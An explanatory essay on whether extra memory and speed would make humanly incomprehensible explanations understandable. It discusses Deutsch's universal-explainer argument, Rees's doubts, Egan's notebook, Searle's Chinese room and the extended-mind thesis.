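# Would more memory and speed make humanly incomprehensible explanations understandable?

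## What would make an explanation incomprehensible to humans?

A humanly incomprehensible explanation would be a correct account of why or how something is the case, but one that no human could understand. Philosophers disagree about whether any exist, and about what would make them incomprehensible. On one view, the only obstacles are that people keep a few things in mind at a time, think slowly and die within a century or so, and enough extra memory and speed would make up for all of these. Others hold that people could not understand some explanations however much memory and speed they had. An intermediate worry is that a person with powerful enough tools would have a correct result and still not understand it.

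Until recently, most examples of incomprehensible explanations were imaginary, but AI systems now find correct arguments faster than people can absorb them. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) records that computers certified the AI-found proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before anyone had written out a complete version for human readers. A month earlier, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) had warned that a correct but incomprehensible proof of the conjecture would be worth less to mathematicians, who hoped to use its techniques in other fields. The same difficulty arises with AI models themselves, whose outputs come from calculations far too large for anyone to follow by eye.

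### Explanation, understanding and verification

An explanation here means an account of why or how something is so, one that someone can write down in finitely many symbols. People can store, copy and pass on any such account, but whoever receives it may not understand it.

Understanding an explanation means grasping it well enough to restate it, use it on new cases and see what would change if a part changed. Many philosophers describe understanding in similar terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics, who can make sense of an engine they have never seen before and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. This definition is based on ability and leaves out the feeling of having understood, because that feeling is a poor guide. People often believe they know how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive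 a bicycle, but according to the psychologist Frank Keil, whose work the encyclopedia cites, they are often badly mistaken.

People can also have the ability without the feeling of understanding. Boudry (2019), in *Human intelligence*, repeats the physicist Richard Feynman's remark that nobody understands quantum mechanics. Yet physicists restate the theory, build new devices with it and work out what would follow if one of its terms were different. They understand it by the ability test, but they lack an intuitive picture of it. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2019), in *The end of science?*, distinguish "representational access", which is having an accurate scientific account of something, from "imaginative understanding", which is immediate, intuitive comprehension of that account. Understanding in the sense of the ability test lies somewhere between these two extremes. If understanding required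 an intuitive picture, a great deal of established science would already be incomprehensible.

Having a correct explanation is not enough for understanding it, as an example from Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, illustrates. Biologists' models of a population often assume that any animal is equally likely to mate with any other. Where animals mate with their neighbours instead, such a model underestimates inbreeding, and biologists correct it by using a number smaller than the real head count, called the effective population. Strevens imagines a student who has learned the formulas for this number by rote. The student gets the straightforward exercises right and knows the explanation is correct, having learned it from a competent teacher, but has no idea why the model needs any number other than the real one. Strevens allows that the student understands a little.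 Understanding therefore comes in degrees, and presumably incomprehensibility does too, since someone may follow the outline of an argument but none of its details, or follow every detail without seeing how they fit together.

Verification establishes that an argument is correct, whether or not anyone understands it. In mathematics its strictest form is the formal proof, in which every step is written out so that a program can check it. The standard example of verification without full understanding is the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing the problem to a finite list of configurations and having a computer check them all, which nobody could do by hand. Mathematicians argued about the proof, but Thurston, in *On proof and progress in mathematics*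 (1994), thought that the argument had little to do with doubts about the theorem and that people still wanted to understand it. A formal proof followed in 2005, but Srivastava (2026), in *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine*, reports that mathematicians are still looking for a proof that explains why four colours suffice, and describes the gap as one between knowing that the theorem is true and knowing why.

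People can also understand a piece of mathematics before anyone has verified it. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to do what mathematicians want from it, since a flawed argument can introduce ideas that turn out to be right and useful. A plausible example from Fukui's history is the Italian school of algebraic geometry, which from the 1880s to the 1930s produced deep theorems based on foundations that later mathematicians judged unsound and had to rebuild. Some of the school's claims were false, which is a reason to check insights before trusting them.

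In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede propose reserving the word "proof" for arguments that people can share and learn something from. This would change only what we call a computer-checked argument that nobody follows. The argument would still establish its conclusion, and the question of what it would take to follow it would remain.

### What a person has to work with

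Working memory holds the few items a person can keep in mind and combine at once, such as the two numbers in a sum and the digit to carry. Long-term memory stores everything a person has learned. It is far larger, but it fills slowly, and nobody can think with all of it at once. Speed of thought is the number of reasoning steps a person completes in a given time. Together with lifespan, it limits how many steps a person can ever take.

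People get around a small working memory by learning several items as one unit, a chunk, which takes up only one place. In an example from Thurston's essay, mathematicians use the word "manifold" for something they once had to describe with a paragraph about local coordinates and ten determinants, at least one of which must not be zero. A beginner who tries to reason with the paragraph has no room left for anything else until they have absorbed it and can think of it as one word. Thurston also observes that mathematicians break a proof into intermediate results so that they do not have to hold too much logic in mind at once.

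People also use external aids, which are anything outside the head that stores or processes information for them, such as paper, notation, a computer or a colleague. *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (Avigad, 2026) describes the history of mathematics partly as the invention of ways to carry out complex chains of reasoning with limited computational resources.

### Four obstacles

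An explanation may be too long to read. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of one branch of algebra, fills hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and according to Fukui, no referee ever read all of it. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, with some 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation. If those three gigabytes were plain text, someone reading a thousand characters a minute for eight hours a day would need about seventeen years to read them, while a mind that read a thousand times faster would need about six days.

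Even a short explanation can have too many parts that a person must consider together. Five parts that may all affect one another make ten pairs, and fifty make 1,225, not counting effects that need three parts at once. Boudry gives the example of the climate, whose interlocking processes no scientist could picture in full, which is why scientists build mathematical models and run them on computers. A larger working memory or a good way of grouping the parts into chunks would help here, but reading faster would not help much.

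**Steps in sequence.** Some rules are easy to state but have consequences that appear only after a great many steps. The Mandelbrot set, an intricate shape, comes from a one-line rule: start from zero, then repeatedly square the current number and add a fixed number c. With c = 1 the results are 1, 2, 5, 26 and so on without limit, so 1 is outside the set. With c = −1 they alternate between −1 and 0 forever, so −1 is inside. The astronomer Martin Rees, in *Black holes are simpler than forests and science has its limits*, points out that a modest computer can plot the shape, but nobody could picture it from the rule alone, as they could a circle. Greater speed shortens the time such a chain of steps takes. Extra helpers could divide up a long text, but they can't speed up a single chain, because each step needs the result of the one before.

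**Missing concepts.** Finally, an explanation may use concepts that the person does not have. Usually the person can learn them. The hard case is a concept that no human could learn. Rees suspects that physics may need some concepts of this kind, and that people are no more aware of them than a monkey is of Darwinism. The philosopher Colin McGinn uses the term "cognitive closure" for the condition in which a certain kind of mind, because of how it works, can never grasp certain truths.

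More memory or speed clearly matters when an explanation is too long or has too many parts or steps. Whether it matters when a person lacks a concept is disputed, and depends largely on what a concept is. If every new concept is an abbreviation, as "manifold" is for Thurston's paragraph, then a person who lacks it can unpack the definition into concepts they already have, and the problem becomes one of length or of too many parts. Strevens gives reasons to doubt that this always works. A student can recite a definition without being able to use it, chains of definitions have to end at concepts that have none, and "species", "temperature" and "water" may be scientific concepts without definitions. These reasons suggest that acquiring a concept might take more than extra room for definitions, though they don't show that there are concepts people could never acquire.

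### Multiplying two eight-digit numbers

Long multiplication involves several of these obstacles on a small scale. The school method multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other, so two eight-digit numbers need 8 × 8 = 64 single-digit products. These form eight rows of up to nine digits each, which the person then adds up. Most people can't do this in their heads, because they would have to remember around seventy digits in order while still calculating. Writing the results down makes the task routine, even though it doesn't speed up any single product, because the person only has to think about one digit from each number and a carry at a time. At three seconds each, the 64 products take a little over three minutes.

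People can do all of this without knowing why it works. Thurston lists written multiplication among the things people do by stimulus and response: on seeing 3927 × 253, one writes one number above the other, draws a line underneath, and carries on from there. The reason the method works is that 253 is 200 + 50 + 3, so the answer is the sum of three simpler products:

3927 × 3 = 11,781
3927 × 50 = 196,350
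3927 × 200 = 785,400

These add up to 993,531. The second row starts one place further left because its 5 stands for fifty. Someone who understands this can work out that they could begin with the 200 instead, since the order of adding makes no difference, and that the method would also work in a number system that counted in eights, with a different times table. Someone who knows only the routine gets the same answer but has no way to work out either of these things.

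The explanation of why the method works takes the same few lines for eight-digit numbers as for three-digit ones, and it is much shorter than some of the calculations it covers. So a person who cannot carry out a computation may still understand it, and examples of huge calculations do not, on their own, show that there are huge explanations.

### External aids and an enlarged mind

A person can be given more memory and speed either through external aids, which leave the mind unchanged, or through an enlarged mind, in which the person's own memory and speed of thought have increased. The second is so far hypothetical. With paper, the seventy digits lie on the desk and the person looks at two or three at a time. An enlarged mind could hold all seventy in view together and notice a pattern running across the rows.

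A person who relies on external aids may obtain the result of an explanation without understanding it. Boudry recalls the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that works out the answer to the ultimate question of life, the universe and everything, and prints "42", which nobody can interpret. Srivastava holds that understanding has to be rebuilt in each mind that comes to possess it, and if that is right, a machine cannot simply deliver it. This worry mostly disappears for an enlarged mind, because the explanation would be inside the head. But memory and speed might still not be enough, because some explanations might require something else, such as a concept that no amount of either would produce. Even if an enlarged mind could understand everything, people with ordinary minds and very good computers might not.

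The argument that memory and speed are enough starts from the universal computer, a machine that can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. An ordinary laptop with as much extra storage as it needs is one, and so is a patient person with written rules, a pencil and an endless supply of paper. From this, the physicist David Deutsch concludes that people can understand anything that can be understood. The online essay *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* raises the objection that a kindergartner who had learned a few rules for manipulating symbols could perform any computational operation with no idea why he was doing it.

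## Why might more memory and speed be enough?

Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that more memory and speed could be enough, partly in reply to Martin Rees. In Prospect's interview *Cosmic man* (2010), Rees said there was no particular reason why brains that evolved for life on the African savannah should be able to understand the deepest levels of reality. Just as a chimpanzee can't understand quantum theory, people might be unable to understand some aspects of reality. Deutsch quotes a newspaper's version of the remark, reproduced in The Daily Grail's *Changing Aliens*, in which Rees also says he suspects that the universe may contain intelligent life in forms people can't conceive.

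Rees had more than one kind of limit in mind. Later that year, in the New Statesman (2010), he suggested that physicists might never understand space and time because the mathematics is too hard, and that efforts to understand very complex systems, above all brains, would run into trouble sooner. Both limits sound like shortages of capacity. The chimpanzee's trouble with quantum theory seems different, because the animal has no idea that there is anything to understand.

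Deutsch argues that if people lack only speed and memory, they can make up for it with computers, as they have for centuries with pencil and paper. If they lack something no computer could supply, then Rees is claiming that people could never reach an explanation for part of the world, which Deutsch considers no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

### The argument in steps

Deutsch does not set out the first half of this reply as a list, but it comes to roughly the following:

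1. Every explanation fits into finitely many symbols.
2. Working through an explanation is a computation, a series of steps that each follow a rule.
3. A person with written rules, a pencil and enough paper can carry out any computation.
4. So a person who cannot work through an explanation lacks only memory and speed.
5. Paper, computers or additions to the brain can supply both.

Explanations are finite almost by definition, because an account that nobody could finish stating would be useless to any being, human or alien.

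The claim about pencil and paper goes back to Alan Turing, who in 1936 analysed what a human clerk does when calculating by rule. The clerk looks at a symbol, remembers which of a limited number of states the calculation is in, writes or erases something, and moves on to the next symbol. Turing showed that one machine limited to such moves could imitate any other if its tape held a description of that other machine. A person can make all of these moves while keeping very little in mind.

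Deutsch regards this as a discovery about physics. He told Naval in *The Deutsch Files II* (2024) that the laws of physics determine what a physical object can compute, although mathematicians usually treat the theory of computation as a branch of mathematics. According to the best current laws, visitors from Alpha Centauri could have computers with more speed and memory than ours, but no other advantage. That could be wrong if quantum theory is wrong, but Rees's worry doesn't depend on quantum theory being wrong.

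People also make mistakes, unlike Turing's imaginary machine. Someone who gets one step in a thousand wrong has only about one chance in 22,000 of completing 10,000 steps without an error. If they do every step twice, and a mistake remains only when both attempts go wrong, that chance rises to about 99 per cent, provided the mistakes are independent. So people can make their work more reliable by spending more time on it. This supports Deutsch's argument, because he thinks people can always get more time.

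He also thinks people could add to the brain itself. He told Patel in the interview *David Deutsch* that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Patel doubted that anyone could expand memory and speed so easily. This is a fair doubt about engineering, but it gives little support to Rees, who was suggesting a limit that no engineering would remove.

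The weakest step is the claim that working through an explanation is a computation. Checking that each line follows from the last is clearly a computation, but grasping the explanation may be something more. Rees objects in *We'll Never Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding* (2014) that "being computable isn't the same as being conceptually graspable". Deutsch can answer that understanding happens in brains, which are physical objects, and that a universal computer can imitate any physical object. If so, understanding an explanation is also a computation, though not necessarily the same one as checking its lines.

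### Why Deutsch thinks a further limit would be supernatural

Some aliens might have a special brain part that gives them concepts people can't form. In Patel's interview, Deutsch imagines a similar case, a person born without the part of the brain responsible for love or for mathematical insight. That part must affect the rest of the brain by sending electrical signals and changing the concentrations of chemicals. A device that computed which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust would have the same effects, so surgeons could in principle implant one. By the same reasoning, a computer could perform the function of the aliens' special part.

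The remaining possibility is a limit on understanding that no computer could remedy. Deutsch argues against it from his view that a good explanation's details can't easily be changed without spoiling the explanation. In Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Persephone has to spend part of each year in the underworld, but a different god with a different grievance would explain winter just as well. Deutsch thinks that a realm which only superhumans can explain is arbitrary in the same way, because anyone could put its border wherever they liked and no observation would count against them.

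He does accept limits that are supported by an argument. He reminded Patel that mathematicians have proved that almost all mathematical propositions are undecidable, meaning that they can be neither proved nor disproved. Even such a limit need not stop people from understanding nature. If a law of physics contained a function that nobody could compute, physicists could still write the function down and study its properties, although they would be unable to make some predictions.

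This is a reasonable demand to make of anyone who claims to have found a limit, but it does less to show that there isn't one. Deutsch told Patel that his position is philosophical and that no experiment could refute it. Chimpanzees have a limit of just this kind, and it isn't supernatural. Rees doesn't say that the world is inexplicable either. In *What are the limits of human understanding* he suggests that organic post-humans or intelligent machines might get further than people can. To call that arbitrary, Deutsch needs a reason why the series from bacteria through chimpanzees to people should stop at people.

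### From computing to explaining

Deutsch's reason is that people are universal explainers, able to create and understand any explanation that can be understood at all. This claim is much stronger than computational universality, which has an exact definition but guarantees only that a machine could run the right program, not that anyone has written it. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch said that a universal machine mainly lacks knowledge, including the knowledge of how to write the program for a given task.

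A perfect prediction may explain nothing. Deutsch gives the example of a network of dominoes arranged so that whether a certain one falls depends on whether a number is prime. Someone could follow every collision and correctly predict that this domino will stay standing, yet learn nothing about prime numbers, which are the reason it stays up. Rees makes a similar point about water. A computer that solved the equations for every atom in a breaking wave would not give scientists the understanding they want, because they explain waves with concepts such as viscosity and turbulence. Both men think computation alone is not explanation, but they disagree about whether people could always find the concepts needed.

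Deutsch told Patel he would guess that someone could give an ape a fully human intellect by making intricate changes to its neurons. An ape has much less memory than a person, but he didn't think that would matter greatly, since people use only a little of what they know at any one moment. On this account, a chimpanzee can't understand quantum theory mainly because it lacks the right program. Extra memory and speed alone would just make it quicker at what it can already do. They would be enough only for a mind that already had the right program.

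To get from computing to explaining, Deutsch therefore assumes that people already have a program that can understand explanations, and that no other program could reach explanations theirs can't. Computational universality doesn't establish either assumption. It implies that a brain with enough added memory could run any program that can understand a given explanation, but not that people have that program or could write it. For that they need creativity, by which Deutsch means the ability to come up with explanations that nobody had before. He thinks learners need it too, because they can't copy an idea directly from another person's mind and have to guess what that person means.

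The main support for the premise is the record of what people have explained. Deutsch told Nautilus that the knowledge in genes can only concern things that affected whether some gene got passed on, which is why evolution never produced an animal with inborn knowledge of quasars. But people have explained quasars, atoms and curved spacetime, none of which mattered for survival on the savannah. Rees finds this remarkable and suspects that such luck may run out, but if people are universal explainers, their success wasn't luck.

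The record of successes supports Deutsch's view, but it shows only that human understanding reaches a long way. A program with a distant limit would have produced the same record so far. In the book, Deutsch grants that there might be further levels of universality and only tentatively assumes there are none. In a later essay on the Oxford Martin School website, he argued that universality makes an artificial general intelligence possible, but that nobody was yet close to knowing what brains do to achieve their unique abilities. Without that knowledge, it's hard to be confident about the limits of the program that brains run.

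### Egan's very large notebook

The science fiction writer Greg Egan made a version of the argument three years before Deutsch's book appeared. In a 2008 conversation, excerpted in the blog post *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), he compares two of his own computers. His 1988 Amiga could do anything his 2008 iMac could, except respond to outside events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. Each disk held 880 kilobytes, so replacing one gigabyte of memory would have taken well over a thousand of them. Egan suspects that something broadly similar is true of minds. If people met billion-year-old aliens, he thinks, they could make sense of whatever the aliens had to say, given enough patience "and a very large notebook".

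Egan claims less than Deutsch does. In Egan's scenario, aliens already have the explanation and are willing to share it, so people only have to follow it. He leaves open whether people would ever have thought of it themselves, which avoids many of the difficulties about creativity. But Egan puts the extra memory in a notebook, whereas Deutsch sometimes puts it inside the brain, so Egan's version depends more on people being able to understand things they keep mostly on paper.

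Some contributors to online forums have defended similar views by comparing achievements. They argue that chimpanzees could never fly, launch rockets or talk across oceans as people do, however long they tried, but that it is hard to name anything useful that a superintelligence could do and people couldn't do with unlimited time. This argument is less persuasive than it looks, because a chimpanzee couldn't have named rockets as something it was missing, and if some ideas are beyond people, people would likewise fail to name them.

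A better argument answers the objection that earthworms and ants also have neurons, so if neurons were enough for universality, ants should understand people. People can learn to carry out arbitrary computations, and they invented the theory of computation themselves, but nobody can teach an ant to do this. That is a difference in kind between people and ants, though it leaves open whether there could be another such difference between people and a more capable mind.

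### Finite memory and short lives

Strictly speaking, no brain or laptop is a universal computer, because a universal computer needs unlimited memory. In his conversation with Pinker, Deutsch replies that his own computer behaves exactly like a universal machine as long as he doesn't run into its limits. A person who runs into a limit can add more memory.

People can't keep adding memory forever if they can reach only a finite amount of matter, as Patel pointed out. Deutsch guesses that there is no such limit, and notes that theories of cosmology change about once a decade. But his argument doesn't depend on that guess. If matter is finite, it is finite for aliens and machines too, so an explanation too big for the universe would be beyond everyone's understanding, not just that of humans.

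Many critics object instead that universality in principle is a poor guide to what anyone will manage in practice. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* argues that Deutsch confuses the two, since computers that can all run the same programs still differ enormously in what they get done. A commenter on the Egan interview points out that differences in software matter just as much. Of two chess programs running on the same hardware, one was rated about 400 points higher, enough to score about ten points in every eleven games against the other. The same commenter doubts that being able to follow all of the physicist Edward Witten's thoughts, given unlimited time, means much for someone whose time is limited.

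Neither Deutsch nor Egan denies any of this. A contributor to the forum thread *Greg Egan and the Incomprehensible* reads Egan as holding that much faster AIs would still beat people in practice, but that people would be their equals if the AIs were slowed down. So the objection doesn't refute the conclusion, but it does show how limited it is. If an alien thinks a thousand times as fast as a person and needs a year to work through an explanation, the person needs a thousand years. The person would have to live far longer or think far faster. Otherwise, many people would have to take turns at the work, and it's unclear that any one of them would understand the whole explanation.

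*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* also objects that radical enhancement would produce a different kind of intelligence, so its successes would not be evidence of what human beings can understand. This seems partly a dispute about words. Someone whose memory grew gradually over many years could reasonably say that they now understood things that used to be beyond them, much as adults say about their childhood. But the rest of us would understand no more than before, and the enhanced person might be unable to explain those things to us.

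### Where would universality begin?

People also differ widely in what they manage to learn. Patel raised this with Deutsch, citing a national literacy survey that placed 21 to 24 per cent of Americans at the lowest level. Patel described them as unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could explain quantum computing.

Deutsch said that they could, except for those with serious brain defects. He argued that such a large share of the population could not all have faulty hardware, so the difference must lie in what they had learned and wanted to learn. Brett Hall, who interviewed him in another conversation, would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Some of Deutsch's relatives, forced to migrate, quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak. Patel replied with studies of identical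 twins raised in different families, whose IQ scores had a correlation of 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. Deutsch suggested that adoptive parents might be unknowingly responding to some trait that the twins shared and that researchers had never measured.

That reply is hard to test and not very plausible, as Patel noted, because the trait would have to be too subtle for researchers to find and yet influence many different families in the same way. But universality doesn't depend on that reply. People might inherit large differences in memory and learning speed and still all be able to reach the same explanations, though some would need far more time and help. Deutsch also claims that almost all the differences come from knowledge and motivation, but he could drop that claim and keep the argument about limits.

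It's harder to say where the ability starts. If some people are universal explainers and people with severe brain damage are not, there should be a boundary between them. Sceptics on the forums ask at what IQ it falls and what changes there. If universality instead comes in degrees, some other being might have more of it than the cleverest person.

Computing has sharp boundaries. A calculator that can only add and multiply, in an order fixed beforehand, is not universal however much memory it has. It becomes universal if it can also choose its next step according to its last result and keep repeating steps. Defenders can also explain why the boundary should lie close to the human range, since much simpler animals able to cross it would presumably have built a civilisation first. But defenders can't yet say which mental ability corresponds to the one the calculator lacked, or show that nearly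 all adults have it. One forum contributor proposes imagining a person whose only task in life is to understand a single theorem by the mathematician Terence Tao, with experts always available to answer questions. Many people would probably succeed. Others on the forums say they know adults who will never understand decimal points, however long they study, and nobody seems to have run the experiment.

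### When working memory suddenly fails

A stroke damaged one forum contributor's working memory. The contributor reports still managing simple problems but losing track at a second level of indirection. "Open box 3" involves no indirection. "Open the box named on the note in box 3" has one level, and if that note only gives the location of another note, there are two. This loss was more abrupt than the gradual fading we might expect if only quantity were missing. About two weeks into recovery, the contributor reinvented the idea of making lists and suddenly felt much cleverer.

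An abrupt failure can result from a lack of memory or speed alone. If a problem requires a person to combine four items and they can hold only three, they may fail completely rather than solve three quarters of it. The lists also support Deutsch's view, since they worked by supplying memory from outside the head. But this is one person's recollection of an injury, so it doesn't show what a healthy person would gain from a larger working memory.

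Harald Striepe, another commenter on Egan's interview, argues that conscious understanding requires modeling many things simultaneously, which is different from carrying out a single stream of tasks. A computer scientist would answer that a universal machine can run any set of simultaneous processes by doing one step of each in turn, and will reach the same result later. Someone turning the pages of Egan's notebook could do the same, but would still have only a few parts in mind at any moment.

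## Does a person who relies on aids understand?

Deutsch quotes a remark he attributes to Einstein: "My pencil and I are more clever than I." Few people would dispute that. But a person who relies heavily on paper or a computer may end up with a correct explanation that they don't understand. Or perhaps the person and the aid understand it together, and it's a mistake to ask whether the person alone does.

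### The man who memorised the rules

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* retells a 1961 story by Anatoly Dneprov in which 1,400 mathematics students spend four hours in a stadium doing small calculations on binary numbers and passing the results to their neighbours. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

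Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, turned a similar story into the best-known argument about computers and understanding. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rulebook in English. The rules identify Chinese symbols only by their shapes and specify which ones to hand back when he receives others. He doesn't know that one batch is a story, another is a set of questions about it, and the symbols he hands back are the answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers look just like a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

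A common reply is that Searle is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. On this view, the whole system understands Chinese even though Searle doesn't, much as a brain understands English even though no single neuron does.

Searle answers that the man could memorise all the rules and symbols, do the calculations in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still have no idea that the story is about a hamburger.

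Searle meant this as an argument about machines, but to hold a conversation, the man he describes would need far more memory and speed than any human being has. The programs that now converse fluently in Chinese are language models. Even a small one may contain seven billion numbers and need about fourteen billion additions and multiplications to produce one word or part of a word. A person who took three seconds over each calculation and never stopped would need about 1,300 years to finish. With enough memory and speed, Searle's man could give answers in Chinese, but he still couldn't read them.

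Some philosophers deny that Searle would become the whole system by memorising it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Cole and Ned Block think the result would be more like two people in one head. If someone asked in Chinese what he had for breakfast, the answer would come from the program and its data, and might have nothing to do with what Searle ate. So perhaps the second person would understand Chinese. This may rescue the idea of a thinking machine, but it doesn't help a person who wants to understand something himself, because the understanding would belong to someone else.

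The rulebook that Searle's man memorises doesn't explain what the symbols mean or why the answers are right, so his case is weak evidence that more memory and speed are not enough whatever the memory contains. If he had memorised a Chinese dictionary and grammar written in English, he would have gone a long way towards learning Chinese. Deutsch and Egan, unlike Searle, have in mind someone who has an explanation but lacks the memory or time to take it in. The philosopher Tim Crane argues, in a passage that the encyclopedia quotes, that if the man took his memorised rules out among Chinese people and began to act in their world, he would probably soon realise what the symbols meant. If Crane is right, the man mainly lacks a connection between the symbols and the things he already knows.

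### Does it matter how slow the work is?

Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, reply to Searle with a story about a different room, a dark one in which a man waves a magnet up and down. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell had proposed in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves, and a moving magnet produces such waves, but the room stays dark. Churchland and Churchland explain that the man is moving the magnet too slowly, by a factor of about a million billion, though a critic at the time might have concluded that Maxwell was wrong. If the magnet goes up and down once a second, each electromagnetic wave is about 300,000 kilometres long, and human eyes respond only to waves shorter than a thousandth of a millimetre.

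The Churchlands agree with Searle that his room doesn't understand Chinese, because they doubt that a machine following rules one at a time works enough like a brain. But they deny that this shows manipulating symbols could never amount to understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that Searle has slowed the calculations down so much that people no longer recognise them as understanding. That is a good reason to distrust our first impression of the room as a whole, but a weaker reason to doubt the man inside, who can tell us in English that he has no idea what the story was about.

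Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, makes the stronger claim that speed is part of intelligence. He compares two machines that run the same program, one a million times slower than the other. Only the fast one can guide a body through the real world. If it needs a second to decide whether to cross a road, the slow one needs eleven and a half days. Dennett adds that only relative speed matters, so a slow mind would do just as well in a world where everything else was slow too.

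This matters less for explanations, because a proof doesn't change while someone reads it. The encyclopedia contrasts Dennett with the philosopher Tim Maudlin, who holds that something can think even if it is extremely slow. The encyclopedia adds that meeting aliens who processed information a thousand times faster than people would show nothing about whether people understand their own languages.

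Slowness can still hinder understanding indirectly. A reader who takes a year to read an argument will have forgotten most of the first page by the time they reach the last. They can reread the first page, but then they will begin to forget the last one.

### Otto's notebook

Perhaps the pages on the desk are already part of the reader's mind. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that things outside the head can be part of a mind if they play the right role in a person's thinking. One of their examples is the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players can rotate a shape 90 degrees in their heads in about a second, or press a button to rotate it on the screen in about three tenths of a second, including the time to choose the button. They often press it just to find out whether the shape will fit. If a brain implant rotated the shape, we would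 count that as part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently.

Clark and Chalmers go on to argue that beliefs can be outside the head as well, which the philosopher Brie Gertler regards as the more contentious part of their case. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, carries a notebook where he writes down whatever he learns. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, and Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook.

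They don't think that everything a person could look up is part of that person's mind. They point to four features of Otto's case:

- He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He accepts it automatically when he finds it.
- He consciously accepted it at some time in the past, which is why he wrote it down.

They call the last condition arguable, because people may acquire some beliefs without ever having consciously accepted them.

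A scientist's working notes, which she wrote herself and consults every day, could meet all four conditions. Egan's very large notebook would probably not meet the second if finding the right page took a morning. A proof that a computer printed overnight fails the fourth, since nobody has yet accepted any line of it. Clark and Chalmers expect the internet to fail several of the conditions for most people.

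Even when a notebook passes, it has only been shown to hold beliefs, and a person can believe every line of an explanation without understanding it. We can apply Clark and Chalmers's test here by asking whether we would count the same thing as understanding if it happened inside the head. Strevens's student has memorized the formulas for the effective population and can produce them at once, but he understands very little. Copying them into Otto's notebook would give Otto no more understanding than the student has.

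The test gives a similar result when a computer does the reasoning. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jack Copeland suggests that parts of our brains solve tensor equations, which are fairly advanced mathematics, when we catch a cricket ball. Nobody thinks a good fielder therefore understands tensor equations. If surgeons implanted a chip that proved theorems and passed on only the results, its owner would not understand the proofs either.

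So extra hardware inside the skull enlarges a person's mind only if the person can think with what it holds and combine that with other things they know. For this reason, the plug-in module for extra short-term memory that Clark and Chalmers imagine sounds more promising than the theorem-proving chip.

### Abilities, compression and steps

Whether understanding can extend to paper or a computer depends partly on what understanding is. The philosopher Alison Hills treats understanding as a set of abilities much like those in the ability test, plus the ability to work out the conclusion from a given reason.

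Many abilities depend on tools. A tailor can sew, even though he needs a needle to do it. But having a chauffeur doesn't make a man able to drive, however reliably he gets where he is going. Pencil and paper seem more like the needle, because the person still decides what to write and what to do next. A computer that supplies a finished explanation on request is more like the chauffeur. But if the person can use the computer to explore a new question, changing one assumption and working out why the result changes, the ability seems to be at least partly theirs. On Hills's account, then, people with good notes could in principle understand as much as people with enlarged minds, though more slowly.

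The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* (2026), by the neuroscientist Tony Zador, puts more weight on the size of a theory. A good theory is a short description of many observations. For example, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained the nerve impulse with four variables. In their theory, sodium rushes into the cell, potassium flows out more slowly, and the two together produce a spike. People can run a theory this short in their heads, and Zador thinks this ability produces the feeling of understanding.

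AI models can hold much more information than people can, so they need short theories less. Zador describes an experiment in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits. The model predicted the planets' positions very accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to infer the force of gravity, its answers implied different laws for different parts of the data. It had apparently learned a patchwork of rules that worked for the orbits in its training data instead of the single law behind them.

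How large a theory a person can hold in their head depends on their mental capacity. Zador suggests in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that a proof mathematicians cannot yet follow may be the mathematical version of a prediction without understanding. By the same reasoning, someone with a hundred times as much working memory might run a theory with four hundred variables as easily as a physiologist runs one with four. Of the three accounts, Zador's is therefore the most favourable to the view that people lack only memory and speed.

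But being able to run a short theory in one's head is only part of its value. Newton's law of gravity also covers falling apples and tides, which a patchwork of rules about orbits does not. A large enough mind could memorise and run the whole patchwork without knowing the law. It might even be less likely than we are to find the law, since it would feel less need for anything shorter.

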